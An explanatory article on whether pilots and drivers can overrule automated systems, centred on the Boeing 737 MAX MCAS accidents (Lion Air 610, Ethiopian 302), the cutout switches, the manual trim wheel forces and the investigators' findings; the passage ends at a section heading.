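# Cutout switches, manual backups and driver overrides: whether people can overrule a machine when it matters

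## What is an override path, and what must go right for it to work?

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flying from Addis Ababa to Nairobi, crashed about six minutes after starting its takeoff run, killing all 157 people on board. The pilots had switched off the automatic system that was forcing the nose down, but they could not turn the hand wheel that served as the backup for bringing the nose up again.

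Most machines that act on their own have some control that lets a person overrule them. Airliners have cutout switches and hand wheels. Cars let a driver override automatic braking or turn a function off in a menu, and driverless taxis and software agents come with stop controls. Designers and regulators rely on these controls because a function that sometimes does the wrong thing is easier to accept if somebody can stop it. That reasoning holds only if people can use the control when they need it. At that point they tend to be surprised, short of time and under a high workload, meaning that the situation already takes up much of their attention, memory and strength.

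An override path is the whole sequence by which a person overrules an automatic function, from noticing the fault to regaining control, and the switch, pedal or wheel is only one part of it. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020), the flight computer commanded the nose down again a few seconds after the pilots of flight 302 used the cutout switches, and the tail surface did not move. The switches had worked, but the override path failed because the aircraft was still far out of balance and the pilots could not correct that by hand.

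### Four kinds of override

The most familiar examples are in cars. Automatic emergency braking tracks what is ahead with radar, cameras or both, and uses the distance and closing speed to estimate how soon a collision would happen. When that time runs short, the car usually warns the driver, then brakes by itself if the driver does too little. Sensor or software errors sometimes make the car brake for a bridge, a shadow or a car in the next lane, which drivers call phantom braking. Automatic emergency braking is one of several driver assistance functions, which steer, brake or accelerate while the driver remains responsible. Others include adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car in front, and lane keeping, which steers the car back between the markings.

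A driver can overrule these functions in four ways, and the differences matter more than they may seem to from the driver's seat.

- Opposing the machine with one's own input. The driver holds the steering wheel against a motor that goes on pulling. The machine does not give way, so the contest lasts as long as the fault does and the driver's strength has to last as long too.
- Momentary override. The software detects the driver's input and yields to it, as when a firm press on the accelerator cancels automatic braking. This is quick, because the foot is already near the pedal, but the function comes back afterwards, along with whatever was wrong with it.
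- Cutout. A switch removes power or authority from the function until someone restores it. Touching the brake pedal does this to cruise control. The fault stops for good, and everything the function was doing becomes the driver's job.
- A standing setting. The driver turns the function off in a menu before any fault occurs. Nobody has to react in a hurry, but the driver also gives up the function on the day it would have been right. In many cars automatic emergency braking switches itself back on at the next start.

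Opposing a machine can feel the same as momentarily overriding it, and an operator can't see whether the software gives way. On earlier 737s, pulling on the control column could make the automation give way, but a change on the 737 MAX removed that effect.

### Trim on the 737, and what MCAS did to it

Two surfaces at the tail of an airliner set the angle of its nose. The stabilizer, which is large and moves slowly, sets the aircraft's overall balance. The elevator is the smaller hinged surface behind it, which the pilots move with the control column. Trimming means setting the stabilizer so that the aircraft holds its path with no force on the column. On the 737, a scale shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, from 0 (fully nose-down) to 17 (nose-up). Flight 302 took off at 5.6. Mistrim is the difference, in units, between the stabilizer's position and the position that would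 require no column force. A pilot can hold the nose up against a mistrim by pulling continuously on the column.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software that moved the stabilizer nose-down without any action by the pilots. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, explained its purpose in FAA (2020), a preliminary review of the aircraft. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall and in hard maneuvers, they made the control column lighter to pull than the regulations allow. Boeing designed MCAS to tilt the stabilizer slightly nose-down in those conditions, which made the column heavier again. Pilots would rarely encounter such conditions in normal flying.

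MCAS activated when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. It then moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, by at most 2.5 degrees per activation, according to the final version of the regulator's review, FAA (2022).

The weak point was that MCAS, as Boeing first delivered it, took the angle of attack from only one sensor on any given flight, although the 737 MAX has two, one on each side of the nose. Shortly after flight 302 took off, its left sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The left sensor's false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and then MCAS once the flaps were up. The first MCAS activation lasted nine seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1.

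Four controls in the cockpit bear on the stabilizer in some way. The Ethiopian investigators' description of them comes to this:

| Control | What it does | Effect on the original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Moves the elevator; leaves the stabilizer where it is | Opposed MCAS by muscle without stopping it |
| Thumb switches on the control wheel | Run the electric trim motor, nose-up or nose-down | Stopped or reversed it, but MCAS could act again five seconds after release |
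| Cutout switches on the center console | Remove power from the trim motor | Stopped it, and disabled the thumb switches too |
| Hand wheel beside each pilot's knee | Moves the stabilizer through cables, about 15 turns a unit | Stopped it if a pilot gripped the wheel; could undo the movement if a pilot could turn it |

Using the hand wheel with the motor off is an example of manual reversion, which means going back to muscle power or a simpler mechanical link when the powered function is off or has failed.

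The five-second restart made the momentary override weaker than it looked. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau traces the restart to an assumption that pilots would hold the thumb switch until the aircraft was fully back in trim. If a pilot stopped sooner and the sensor still read high, the next nose-down movement would start from a worse position. On flight 302, the captain's first correction lasted two seconds and reversed 0.2 of the 2.5 units.

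On every 737, pulling the column back normally trips a switch that interrupts any nose-down command to the trim motor. This worked well against a runaway motor, because pilots instinctively pull back when the nose drops. But MCAS was meant to make the column heavier as a pilot pulled, so it had to keep working during the pull. Boeing therefore changed the switching so that pulling no longer interrupted the motor while MCAS was active. Pilots could still pull against the nose-down trim, but pulling no longer stopped it, and they could not tell this from the feel of the column.

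Boeing has since rewritten MCAS. According to the FAA, the new version compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It moves the stabilizer once per episode of high angle of attack and stops while pilots can still control the nose with the column alone.

### Seven steps

Whatever the machine, a person who overrules it in an emergency has to get through the same sequence:

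1. Notice that the machine is doing something it should not.
2. Understand enough to tell this fault from others that look or feel like it.
3. Choose the control that stops this particular function.
4. Reach it, which may mean letting go of something else.
5. Move it, against whatever force it takes.
6. Have it take effect while there is still time.
7. Control what remains, starting from wherever the fault has left the machine.

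A standing setting spares the driver most of this, because the driver chooses it before the fault occurs. The other kinds of override need nearly all of it, though a control already under the driver's hand or foot is trivial to reach.

The UK CAA's *Handling a trim runaway* (2019), the British aviation regulator's leaflet for light-aircraft pilots, describes how a trainee commercial pilot overrode a runaway electric trim in a simulator. While the trainee was flying straight and level, the regulator made the trim run away nose-up without warning. The trainee first pushed against the yoke, then tried the trim switch, which did nothing, and the load kept growing. The trainee was evidently confused for the next 15 to 20 seconds, while height and heading wandered, before pressing the red disconnect button on the yoke, which stopped the motor, and then the "off" button on the panel. The whole event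 took most of a minute.

One trainee's experience in one simulator says little about how long an airline crew would need. The trainee noticed the problem immediately because the yoke was moving in their hands, but they were slow to understand it. They tried two wrong responses before the right one, even though the correct button was on the yoke and their training had already covered this malfunction. The leaflet also warns that, in some types of aircraft, three seconds of runaway trim can leave a pilot significantly out of trim and five can make the aircraft almost unmanageable.

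A fault is even harder to understand when it has other symptoms. On flight 302, the bad sensor had been disturbing the captain's instruments for about a minute before MCAS moved anything. During that minute he asked "what's going on?", with the stick shaker running and the autopilot failing to engage, according to the cockpit recording in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). When the nose started to drop, it was one of several abnormal signs.

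### Why a calm demonstration proves little

Someone who demonstrates an override already knows which fault is coming and which control will fix it, so they don't have to notice the problem, understand it or choose a response. Their hands are free, and the machine usually starts from a normal state, so very little remains to control afterwards. The demonstration shows that the control moves and that moving it has the intended effect, which is useful to know but covers only two or three of the seven steps.

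If each of the seven steps went right 95 times in 100 when tested separately, and the steps were independent, the whole sequence would succeed about 70 times in 100, because 0.95 to the seventh power is about 0.70. The 95 is invented, and independence is the more doubtful assumption. In a real emergency, the earlier steps have already used up time and strength, so a success rate from a separate, calm test is too high.

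On the 737, the longer pilots took to notice and understand what MCAS was doing, the more they could have to turn the trim wheel by hand to undo it. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 units a second, and each unit takes 15 turns of the wheel, so every second of movement added about four turns. A full activation added about 37. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau says the wheel can take more effort to turn in certain flight conditions.

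The physical effort an override requires also limits what a crew can do. While the cutout switches were off, the crew of flight 302 pulled on the column with an average of 94 pounds, about 43 kilograms. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. Turning the trim wheel took a hand off the column and made it harder to hold. During the same two and a half minutes, the pilots also talked to air traffic control, set a new altitude and heading, and looked through the warning lights for the cause.

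The help a second person can give has limits. The UK CAA leaflet reprints an account by an American pilot, Robert Snow, of flying a light aircraft with its trim stuck nose-up. Pushing against the trim was annoying at takeoff, but before he had finished one circuit of the airfield it was exhausting and took both hands. His passenger worked the throttles, landing gear and radio, and by the end was pushing on the yoke as well. Snow had understood the problem almost at once, there was no runaway motor to stop, and the flight was short, yet he still had no spare capacity. A pilot alone would have had to take a hand off the controls to work the radio and landing gear or try to fix the trim.

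In a car, the weak point is instead the driver's judgment under time pressure. Overruling automatic braking takes hardly any strength and no reaching, since the accelerator is right beside the brake. But a car braking hard loses nearly 30 kilometers an hour every second, and a driver close behind has to react to that as well. Before pressing the accelerator, the driver must quickly tell phantom braking from braking for a real obstacle, because overriding the brakes when the obstacle is real can drive the car into it.

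## Why did the cutout switches save one 737 MAX flight and not another?

Between October 2018 and March 2019, three 737 MAX crews flew with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read far too high, and on all three flights MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. One Lion Air crew used the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta. The next morning, on the same aircraft, another Lion Air crew opposed MCAS with the thumb switches, never used the cutouts, and crashed into the sea. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the cutout switches within 40 seconds of the first MCAS input, much sooner than the crew that survived, but their aircraft also crashed.

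The switches stopped MCAS on both flights where pilots used them. The flights differed in how far out of trim the aircraft was when the pilots threw the switches, how fast it was flying, and whether anyone in the cockpit had their hands and attention free.

### Lion Air 043

This account of both Lion Air flights comes from *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT. On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the aircraft's left sensor after repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, which read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening with 182 passengers and three pilots in the cockpit. The third pilot, an off-duty first officer also qualified on the MAX, was traveling in the spare seat.

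The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued until landing, about 96 minutes later. The captain had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer before departure. He soon judged that his own display was wrong and handed the controls to the first officer, whose instruments were working correctly.

That left the captain free to look around. When he bent down to get the handbook, the off-duty pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was heavy, and the captain told him to trim. The captain then noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After this happened three times, he treated it as a runaway stabilizer, a malfunction for which 737 pilots memorize a drill, and moved the switches to cutout. According to KNKT, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize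 and understand the problem.

A few minutes later, at about 17,000 feet, the captain put the switches back to normal. The nose-down trimming resumed almost immediately, so he cut the power again and left it off. The flight recorder shows that while the power was back on, the crew again used the thumb switches to trim with the motor several times. From then until landing, the stabilizer's position changed without any electric command, so the pilots must have been turning the hand wheel.

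Flying on to Jakarta was unusual. Boeing had records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 with a stick shaker warning, and only five, including this one, continued to their destination. The captain went on because the aircraft was controllable, the weather was good, and none of the three checklists he had completed called for landing at the nearest suitable airport.

After landing, the crew returned the cutout switches to normal. In the maintenance log, the captain reported disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light for the column's feel system. He did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout. He wrote in a separate safety report that the automatic trim had been "running to the wrong direction", but he filed it outside office hours, and the safety department did not process it until the next working day. An engineer in Jakarta cleaned out the air-pressure lines, ran a test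 and released the aircraft, with no usable record that the cutout switches had worked.

### Lion Air 610

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of the previous flight's problems. The stick shaker started at liftoff. About two minutes later, the flaps had fully retracted and MCAS moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8.

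The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose up. MCAS works only with the flaps up, so extending them kept it off for more than two and a half minutes. The crew had unknowingly found another way to stop MCAS. Boeing had left it out of the flight manuals and pilot training, so the crew had no reason to connect the flaps with the trim. They raised the flaps again, with no discussion on the voice recording, and MCAS resumed.

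For more than five minutes after that, the captain countered each nose-down movement with the thumb switches, usually holding them for three to seven seconds. He generally got the stabilizer back to 5 units or more and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up corrections over the whole flight.

A pilot could hold off MCAS with enough electric trim, but doing so took up most of the captain's attention. He had difficulty holding the headings air traffic control assigned. The controller gave eight heading instructions after the first officer reported a flight control problem, and the crew neither objected nor declared an emergency.

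The first officer could have looked for the cause, but he was busy with the drill and checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the captain had called for. He found the page and began reading more than three and a half minutes after the captain's request. One item requires a stable, trimmed aircraft so that the crew can compare the airspeed readings with a table, but the aircraft was never in that state because MCAS was acting every 10 to 20 seconds. The captain also asked an airline engineer traveling in the cabin to come and look at what was happening.

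Then the captain asked the first officer to take over, but did not mention that he had been trimming nose-up several times a minute to stay level. The first officer took control with the stabilizer at 5.4 units, and the next MCAS activation moved it to 3.4. He pressed the trim switch for one second, which recovered a tenth of a unit. From that activation on, MCAS ran for more than 20 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed for about ten. He was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force when the stabilizer reached 0.3 units, and the recording stopped a minute after he took control.

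KNKT concluded that the captain's training or experience had taught him the need for sustained trim and that the first officer's had not. The first officer's training records included several remarks about difficulty handling the aircraft. But the captain handed over control without warning him, and he had been focused on the handbook until then. Regardless of his skill, the override depended on a technique the captain was using that the first officer did not know about.

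### The bulletin and the emergency directive

On November 6, 2018, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent operators a bulletin saying that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause nose-down stabilizer movement in manual flight. It emphasized the existing drill for a runaway stabilizer, which includes the cutout switches. On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which legally bound the aircraft's operators. On November 11, Boeing sent customers another message about stall warning and "pitch augmentation".

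According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered operators to pass Boeing's instructions on to their pilots but did not require formal training. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the material through a document system called Logipad. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) objects in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* that Logipad gave the airline no way to make sure pilots had read and understood the material.

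The crew of flight 302 did choose the right switches quickly, which suggests that the message had reached at least one of them.

### Ethiopian 302, second by second

The captain of flight 302 was 29 and had about 8,100 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had about 300 hours in total. The left sensor failed just after liftoff, and the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. The third attempt worked, but the false sensor reading had pushed the autopilot's minimum speed far too high, so it lowered the nose to gain speed. When the autopilot disconnected after 32 seconds, the aircraft was descending at 1,400 feet a minute, less than 1,500 feet above the airfield. Four seconds later the flaps were up and MCAS started.

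The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time and come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau.

| Time | Event | Stabilizer, units |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS trims nose-down for about 7 seconds | 2.3 to about 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | about 0.4 to 2.3 |
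| 05:40:38 | Crew moves the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands nose-down again; the stabilizer does not move | 2.3 |
| 05:41:47 to 05:41:56 | First officer tries the hand wheel and reports that it is not working | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Power is back on; two short nose-up presses | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recordings end | |

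The figure of 0.4 comes from MCAS's rate of movement over those seven seconds.

The first officer tried the wheel only very briefly. When the captain asked whether the trim was working, the first officer said it was not and asked whether he could try it manually. The captain told him to try. Nine seconds after the captain's question, the first officer said "It is not working". The captain then told him several times to "keep with me" and said they should climb to 14,000 feet. The bureau's timeline shows no further attempt on the wheel.

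When MCAS moved the stabilizer for the last time, the crew's average pull dropped from 100 pounds to 78 within 3.5 seconds. In that time, the nose went from half a degree up to almost eight degrees down. When the recording ended, the aircraft was flying at 500 knots with its nose more than 40 degrees below the horizon.

### Mistrim, speed and free hands

The nine-second correction before the cutout undid the second MCAS input, as BEA points out, but the crew had never trimmed out the first. When they cut the power, the stabilizer was 2.3 units below its position before MCAS started. The exact mistrim is harder to state because the balanced position shifts with speed. At 15 turns a unit, winding back 2.3 units would have taken about 35 turns of the trim wheel.

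The motor would have done this much faster. It had just moved the stabilizer about 1.9 units in nine seconds, so roughly 11 more seconds on the thumb switches would have covered the rest. The cutout took that option away and left the crew to correct a large mistrim by hand. If they had finished trimming before cutting the power, they would have had little to do with the wheel.

On Lion Air 043, the first officer had been trimming between MCAS activations, and the crew switched the trim motor back on once before the final cutout. After that, they could fly the aircraft normally and adjust the trim with the wheel. Judging by how the aircraft handled, the stabilizer was probably close to trim by the final cutout.

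High speed made the mistrim on flight 302 harder to overcome. The engines stayed near takeoff power for most of the flight. The aircraft was flying at 267 knots just after MCAS started, 332 at the cutout, and between 360 and 375 for most of the time the electric trim was off. Its maximum operating speed was 340 knots. The force of the air on a surface grows with roughly the square of the speed, so at 367 knots it was nearly double what it had been at 267. The pilots therefore had to pull harder on the column, and the trim wheel was harder to turn.

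The captain called out the speed soon after the overspeed warning began, and the first officer acknowledged, but neither reduced the thrust. One reason may be the captain's faulty display. It read more than 20 knots too low, and the striped band that marks a dangerously low speed ran along the entire scale. The stick shaker was warning him that the aircraft was too slow, while the overspeed warning meant it was too fast. The crew may also have left the power on because they wanted to climb.

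The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, did not help them with this. It was still armed, but the flight computer had stopped sending it valid commands after detecting that the left and right airspeeds disagreed. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the pilots received no alert that this had happened.

The remaining difference was how much help the flying pilot had. On flight 043, one pilot flew with accurate instruments, another diagnosed the fault, and the off-duty pilot watched the flight path. On flight 302, the captain had the false readings in front of him and needed the first officer to help him pull back on the column. Certification rules quoted by KNKT limit the pull on a transport aircraft's column to 75 pounds for a short time with two hands, 50 with one hand, and 10 for a long time. The flight 302 crew's average pull of 94 pounds exceeded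 all three limits.

Flight 043 is not a clean test of the cutout procedure. Its crew had luck as well as skill, since the off-duty pilot happened to be on board and the captain happened to know about the new sensor. The faults also differed. The left sensor on flight 302 was off by about 59 degrees, compared with 21 on the Lion Air aircraft, and it had already caused the autopilot to start a descent before MCAS activated.

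### The dispute between investigators

The Ethiopian bureau published its final report on December 23, 2022. BEA notes that the report lists MCAS as the only probable cause and that all its contributing factors concern MCAS. According to KNKT's summary of the bureau's preliminary findings, the bureau had already concluded that the crew performed the runaway stabilizer checklist, used the cutout switches, and confirmed that manual trim was not working.

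The American and French investigators accept that MCAS was a cause but think the Ethiopian report's account is incomplete. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its comments (NTSB, 2022) because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the final report. According to Aviation Week, the board argued in those comments that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures of the time, even with MCAS pushing the nose down. The board later added objections to several of the findings (NTSB, 2023). The French investigators had asked for their comments to go into an appendix, but the bureau linked to a version that was not final.

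BEA's criticism is more detailed, and much of it concerns the 76 seconds between the sensor's failure and the first MCAS input. The stick shaker should have prompted the stall recovery drill, which includes disengaging the autopilot and the autothrottle. Instead, the captain tried repeatedly to engage the autopilot, and the autothrottle stayed on. Neither pilot mentioned the messages that speed and altitude readings disagreed, which BEA believes they never saw. The two hardly discussed what was wrong, and the first officer seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. BEA also says that after MCAS began, the captain used too little electric trim and did not reduce thrust, and the forces on the column and the wheel became unmanageable.

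The recorder data support the points about trim and thrust. Before the cutout, MCAS ran for about 16 seconds, and the captain trimmed for 11 seconds, more slowly than MCAS did. Engine power stayed high while the plane exceeded its speed limit. The data also support the Ethiopian bureau's main findings that the sensor was wrong, MCAS moved the stabilizer unnecessarily, and the crew used the cutouts but did not get the plane back into trim with the wheel.

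The disagreement is over how much weight the crew's actions should carry, and flight recorder data cannot settle it. BEA reports that pilots in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to keep trimming until they had relieved the force on the control column. But those pilots were simulating a known accident, without the surprise or the danger. On the actual flights, neither Lion Air crew consistently trimmed out the column forces, according to KNKT, and neither did the captain of flight 302.

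Three crews in a row did less than Boeing's design relied on them to do, so the design's assumptions were at fault, even if each crew could have done better. During development, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activations and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would trim out each one. KNKT lists that kind of assumption among the contributing factors to the Lion Air crash, alongside the crew's handling, checklist use and communication. This account is more useful than one that names MCAS alone, because it explains why a working cutout switch was not enough. The American claim that the crew could have recovered may well be true, but it is little evidence of how many other crews would have done so.

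### What the recorders leave open

The evidence doesn't show why the captain's long nose-up correction ended. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau places the cutout just after the correction, while BEA places it during the correction. The recorder registers a thumb-switch command only while both cutout switches are in the normal position, so its data would look the same either way. The captain may have released the thumb switch too early, as he had before, or he may still have been pressing it when the power went off. He trimmed too little in both cases, as BEA says, but only in the first would that be a fault in his technique.

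The forces in the last seconds are also uncertain. The Ethiopian bureau's interim report gives a pull by the crew of up to 180 pounds, while its final report gives a calculated figure of up to 110. The voice recording includes the first officer's words about the wheel, but it does not show how hard he tried to turn it or whether he had folded out the handle.

Nobody has established why the crew restored the power. We can only infer that they did, because the recorder could not have registered the two short nose-up presses at 05:43:11 with the switches in cutout. The presses suggest that the captain wanted to use the motor again because the wheel had failed. The crew also tried to engage the autopilot at that moment, so they may have hoped it would take over the flying.

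The motor was available for about ten seconds before MCAS acted again. At the rate of the earlier correction, holding the thumb switch for that time would have raised the stabilizer by about 2 units, to within half a unit of where it had been before MCAS started. This is an estimate, because the higher speed might have slowed the motor. Holding the switch would also have kept MCAS from acting, because the five-second count began only when the pilot let go. The captain instead made two short presses, perhaps out of habit, since pilots rarely need long ones in normal flight.

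## Why was the trim wheel too stiff to turn, and is it usable now?

The first officer of flight 302 reported that the manual trim was not working, but the wheel had probably not broken. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the order under which the MAX returned to service, the FAA concluded from the accident data that he could not turn the wheel because the stabilizer was far out of trim and the aircraft was flying too fast.

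Soon after the crash, The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations* raised the possibility that mistrim had locked the wheel, but left open how much that had contributed. Tests on a simulator and a test rig later in 2019 gave a clearer answer.

The FAA required software that limits how far out of trim a fault can leave the aircraft, and it tested whether people could turn the wheel under those conditions and worse ones. It did not require any change to the wheel.

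### How the wheel moves the tail

The stabilizer pivots near its rear, and a jackscrew, a long threaded rod, holds its front edge. As the rod turns, a nut travels along it and raises or lowers the front edge. Raising the front edge pushes the aircraft's nose down, and lowering it brings the nose up. Either the electric motor or the cables from the hand wheel can turn the rod, and the wheel spins whenever the motor runs.

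The gearing of 15 turns per unit of trim keeps the wheel light enough for a person to turn, but correcting a large mistrim takes many turns.

In flight, a pilot turning the wheel also has to overcome the force of the air on the tail. That force rises steeply with speed and presses the nut harder against the rod's thread, which increases friction.

When the stabilizer is too far nose-down, pilots can keep the nose up only by pulling on the column. Pulling raises the elevator, and the air pushes down on it. Because the elevator is behind the stabilizer's pivot, this force pushes the stabilizer's front edge up, but the wheel has to bring that edge down. The harder the pilots pull to stop the aircraft from diving, the harder it becomes to wind the trim in the direction they need.

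MCAS could also move the stabilizer to positions that pilots would not normally reach with the motor. According to Boeing's figures in the interim report by the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the thumb switches cannot move the stabilizer below 3.85 units when the flaps are up. On flight 302, the first MCAS activation moved it to 2.1 units.

### The tests in Addis Ababa

In July 2019, the Ethiopian investigators set up a 737 MAX training simulator with flight 302's weight, balance and weather, and its thrust and trim at the moment of the cutout. One pilot tried to climb to 14,000 feet by pulling on the column, and then the other helped. Together they raised the nose to between 5 and 10 degrees, but they could not bear the force for as long as they had to hold it. They also tried and failed to fly back and land using only the column and the throttles, with the stabilizer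 at 2.3 units.

To test the wheel, the investigators then found the stabilizer position that needed no force on the column in level flight at 10,000 feet. It was 6.8 units at 220 knots, 6.2 at 250 and 5.3 at 300. Next they set the stabilizer too far nose-down and cut the power to the motor. While one pilot held the aircraft level, another tried to wind the wheel two turns nose-up. If one person could not move it, two tried together.

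| Speed, knots | Stabilizer, units | Mistrim, units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 4.5 | 2.3 | Two turns, with some difficulty |
| 220 | 3.5 | 3.3 | Great difficulty, two turns not completed |
| 220 | 2.5 | 4.3 | Barely moved, less than one turn |
| 250 | 2.5 | 3.7 | Did not move |
| 300 | 2.5 | 2.8 | Did not move |

Speed and mistrim both made the wheel harder to turn. At 220 knots, the pilots could still move it a little with a mistrim of 4.3 units. At 300 knots, they could not move it at all, even with a smaller mistrim of 2.8 units. The stabilizer on flight 302 was at 2.3 units, and the aircraft was flying faster than in any of these tests.

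These results are the pilots' own ratings of difficulty, not measured forces, and they depend on how accurately the simulator reproduced the wheel.

### The tests in Seattle

In December 2019, a team from the Ethiopian bureau, the NTSB, BEA, the FAA and Boeing used Boeing's flight controls test rig to measure the force needed to turn the trim wheel. They did not use Boeing's engineering simulator because its wheel was not calibrated for the MAX.

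| Condition | Force on the wheel, pounds | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9 | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 | Slightly harder, one hand enough |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 | Jerky, with enough strain to affect speech |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units of mistrim | 30 to 40 | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |

The testers thought 15 turns of the wheel at 340 knots would be tiring even with the aircraft in trim, which surprised some of them. The investigators took this as confirmation of what the first officer had said, and concluded that by "not working" he meant the wheel was hard to move.

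The rig could not reproduce the accident because it allows at most 1.5 units of mistrim, while the investigators put flight 302's at about 2.5. The rig's wheel and the training simulator's felt similar on the ground and at 250 knots, but at 340 knots the rig's was noticeably harder to turn. Since the rig closely matched a real aircraft on the ground, the simulator probably made the wheel too light at high speed. If so, the Addis Ababa results may understate the problem.

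Needing two hands was a serious obstacle on flight 302, because a first officer with both hands on the trim wheel could not have helped the captain pull on the column.

The crew may have tried harder to turn the wheel than the interim report's timeline suggests. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarizes the cockpit transcript in the final Ethiopian report. According to that summary, the recording contains a sound like the wheel's handles folding out 31 seconds after the cutout, and both pilots strained to move the wheel. The interim timeline mentions only a brief attempt by the first officer about 40 seconds later. If the transcript is right, the crew used the handles, worked together and still couldn't turn the wheel. But identifying a sound on a recording is a matter of judgment, and the sound doesn't show how much force the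 pilots applied.

### How much force, and how many turns?

The rig measurements allow a rough estimate for flight 302. On the ground, the wheel took about 9 pounds, which is mostly friction. At 340 knots in trim, the air added about 12 pounds, and each unit of mistrim added about 9 more. If the air's share grows with the square of the speed, the force in pounds is approximately

force = 9 + (12 + 9 × mistrim) × (speed ÷ 340)²

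The numbers in this formula come from the ground test and the two tests at 340 knots. The 250-knot test was not used to set them, so it provides a small check. The formula gives 15.5 pounds for that test, and the rig recorded about 15. For the five simulator conditions in the table above, the formula gives 23, 26, 30, 33 and 38 pounds, and the pilots' ratings get worse in the same order.

For a mistrim of 2.5 units at 340 knots, the formula gives about 44 pounds. Flight 302 was flying faster when the first officer tried the wheel, and at 367 knots the formula gives about 49 pounds. The rig could not test beyond 1.5 units of mistrim, so both figures assume that the force keeps rising steadily past that point. By these estimates, the first officer needed more than twice the force that had already affected the testers' speech.

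He also needed to turn the wheel 37.5 times (2.5 units at 15 turns a unit), which the investigators round to about 40. The wheel and the column would have become lighter as the mistrim shrank. At 340 knots, the formula gives 32 pounds after half the turns. But the crew never got past the first few turns, which were the hardest.

Flying more slowly would have reduced the force needed for each turn, but the crew would have needed more turns, because a slower aircraft needs its stabilizer set further nose-up. The investigators calculated that, with the stabilizer at 2.5 units, the crew would need 42 turns at 300 knots, about 56 at 250 and about 65 at 220. Even at 220 knots, the simulator pilots could not complete one turn from that position.

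Reducing thrust also lowers the nose on a 737, because the engines hang below the wings and their thrust pushes the nose up. The FAA's checklist for landing without electric trim warns pilots about this effect. A crew already struggling to hold the nose up would have had to accept some nose-down movement to slow down. Nothing on the recordings shows that the crew of flight 302 considered this, but the effect makes reducing thrust harder than it sounds in hindsight.

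The wheel could have corrected a small mistrim at moderate speed, but by the time flight 302's crew tried it, only the motor could practically move the stabilizer far enough while they kept pulling back on the control column.

### How hard should a pilot have to pull?

The crew's average pull of 94 pounds exceeded every limit in the American rule on controllability, 14 CFR 25.143. Even if both pilots had shared the load equally throughout, each would have held 47 pounds, almost five times the limit for a long pull.

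These limits apply to test flights under set conditions. According to the text quoted by the Ethiopian investigators, the aircraft must be in trim, or as near to it as practical, before a test of the short-term limits. The rule also says pilots must be able to change from one flight condition to another without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

Another rule, 14 CFR 25.255, covers aircraft that are out of trim. The test mistrim is either the amount the trim system produces in three seconds at its normal rate or the most the autopilot can hold in level flight at high cruising speed, whichever is greater. On flight 302, the captain's thumb switches moved the stabilizer about 0.2 units a second, so three seconds would produce about 0.6 units. The mistrim when the first officer tried the wheel was about four times that.

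The same rule allows a pull of up to 125 pounds to recover from an overspeed while out of trim. That is more than 94 pounds, but only for a brief recovery, not for minutes.

Boeing's safety reasoning did not depend on the hand wheel either. In 2019 the company told the NTSB that pilots could use the column alone, or stabilizer trim, to return the aircraft to steady flight after an unwanted MCAS input. Its engineers and test pilots saw the cutout switches as something pilots could eventually use after repeated inputs. They assumed pilots would trim out each input, so they expected little trim would be left to wind by hand.

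### Letting the nose drop to free the wheel

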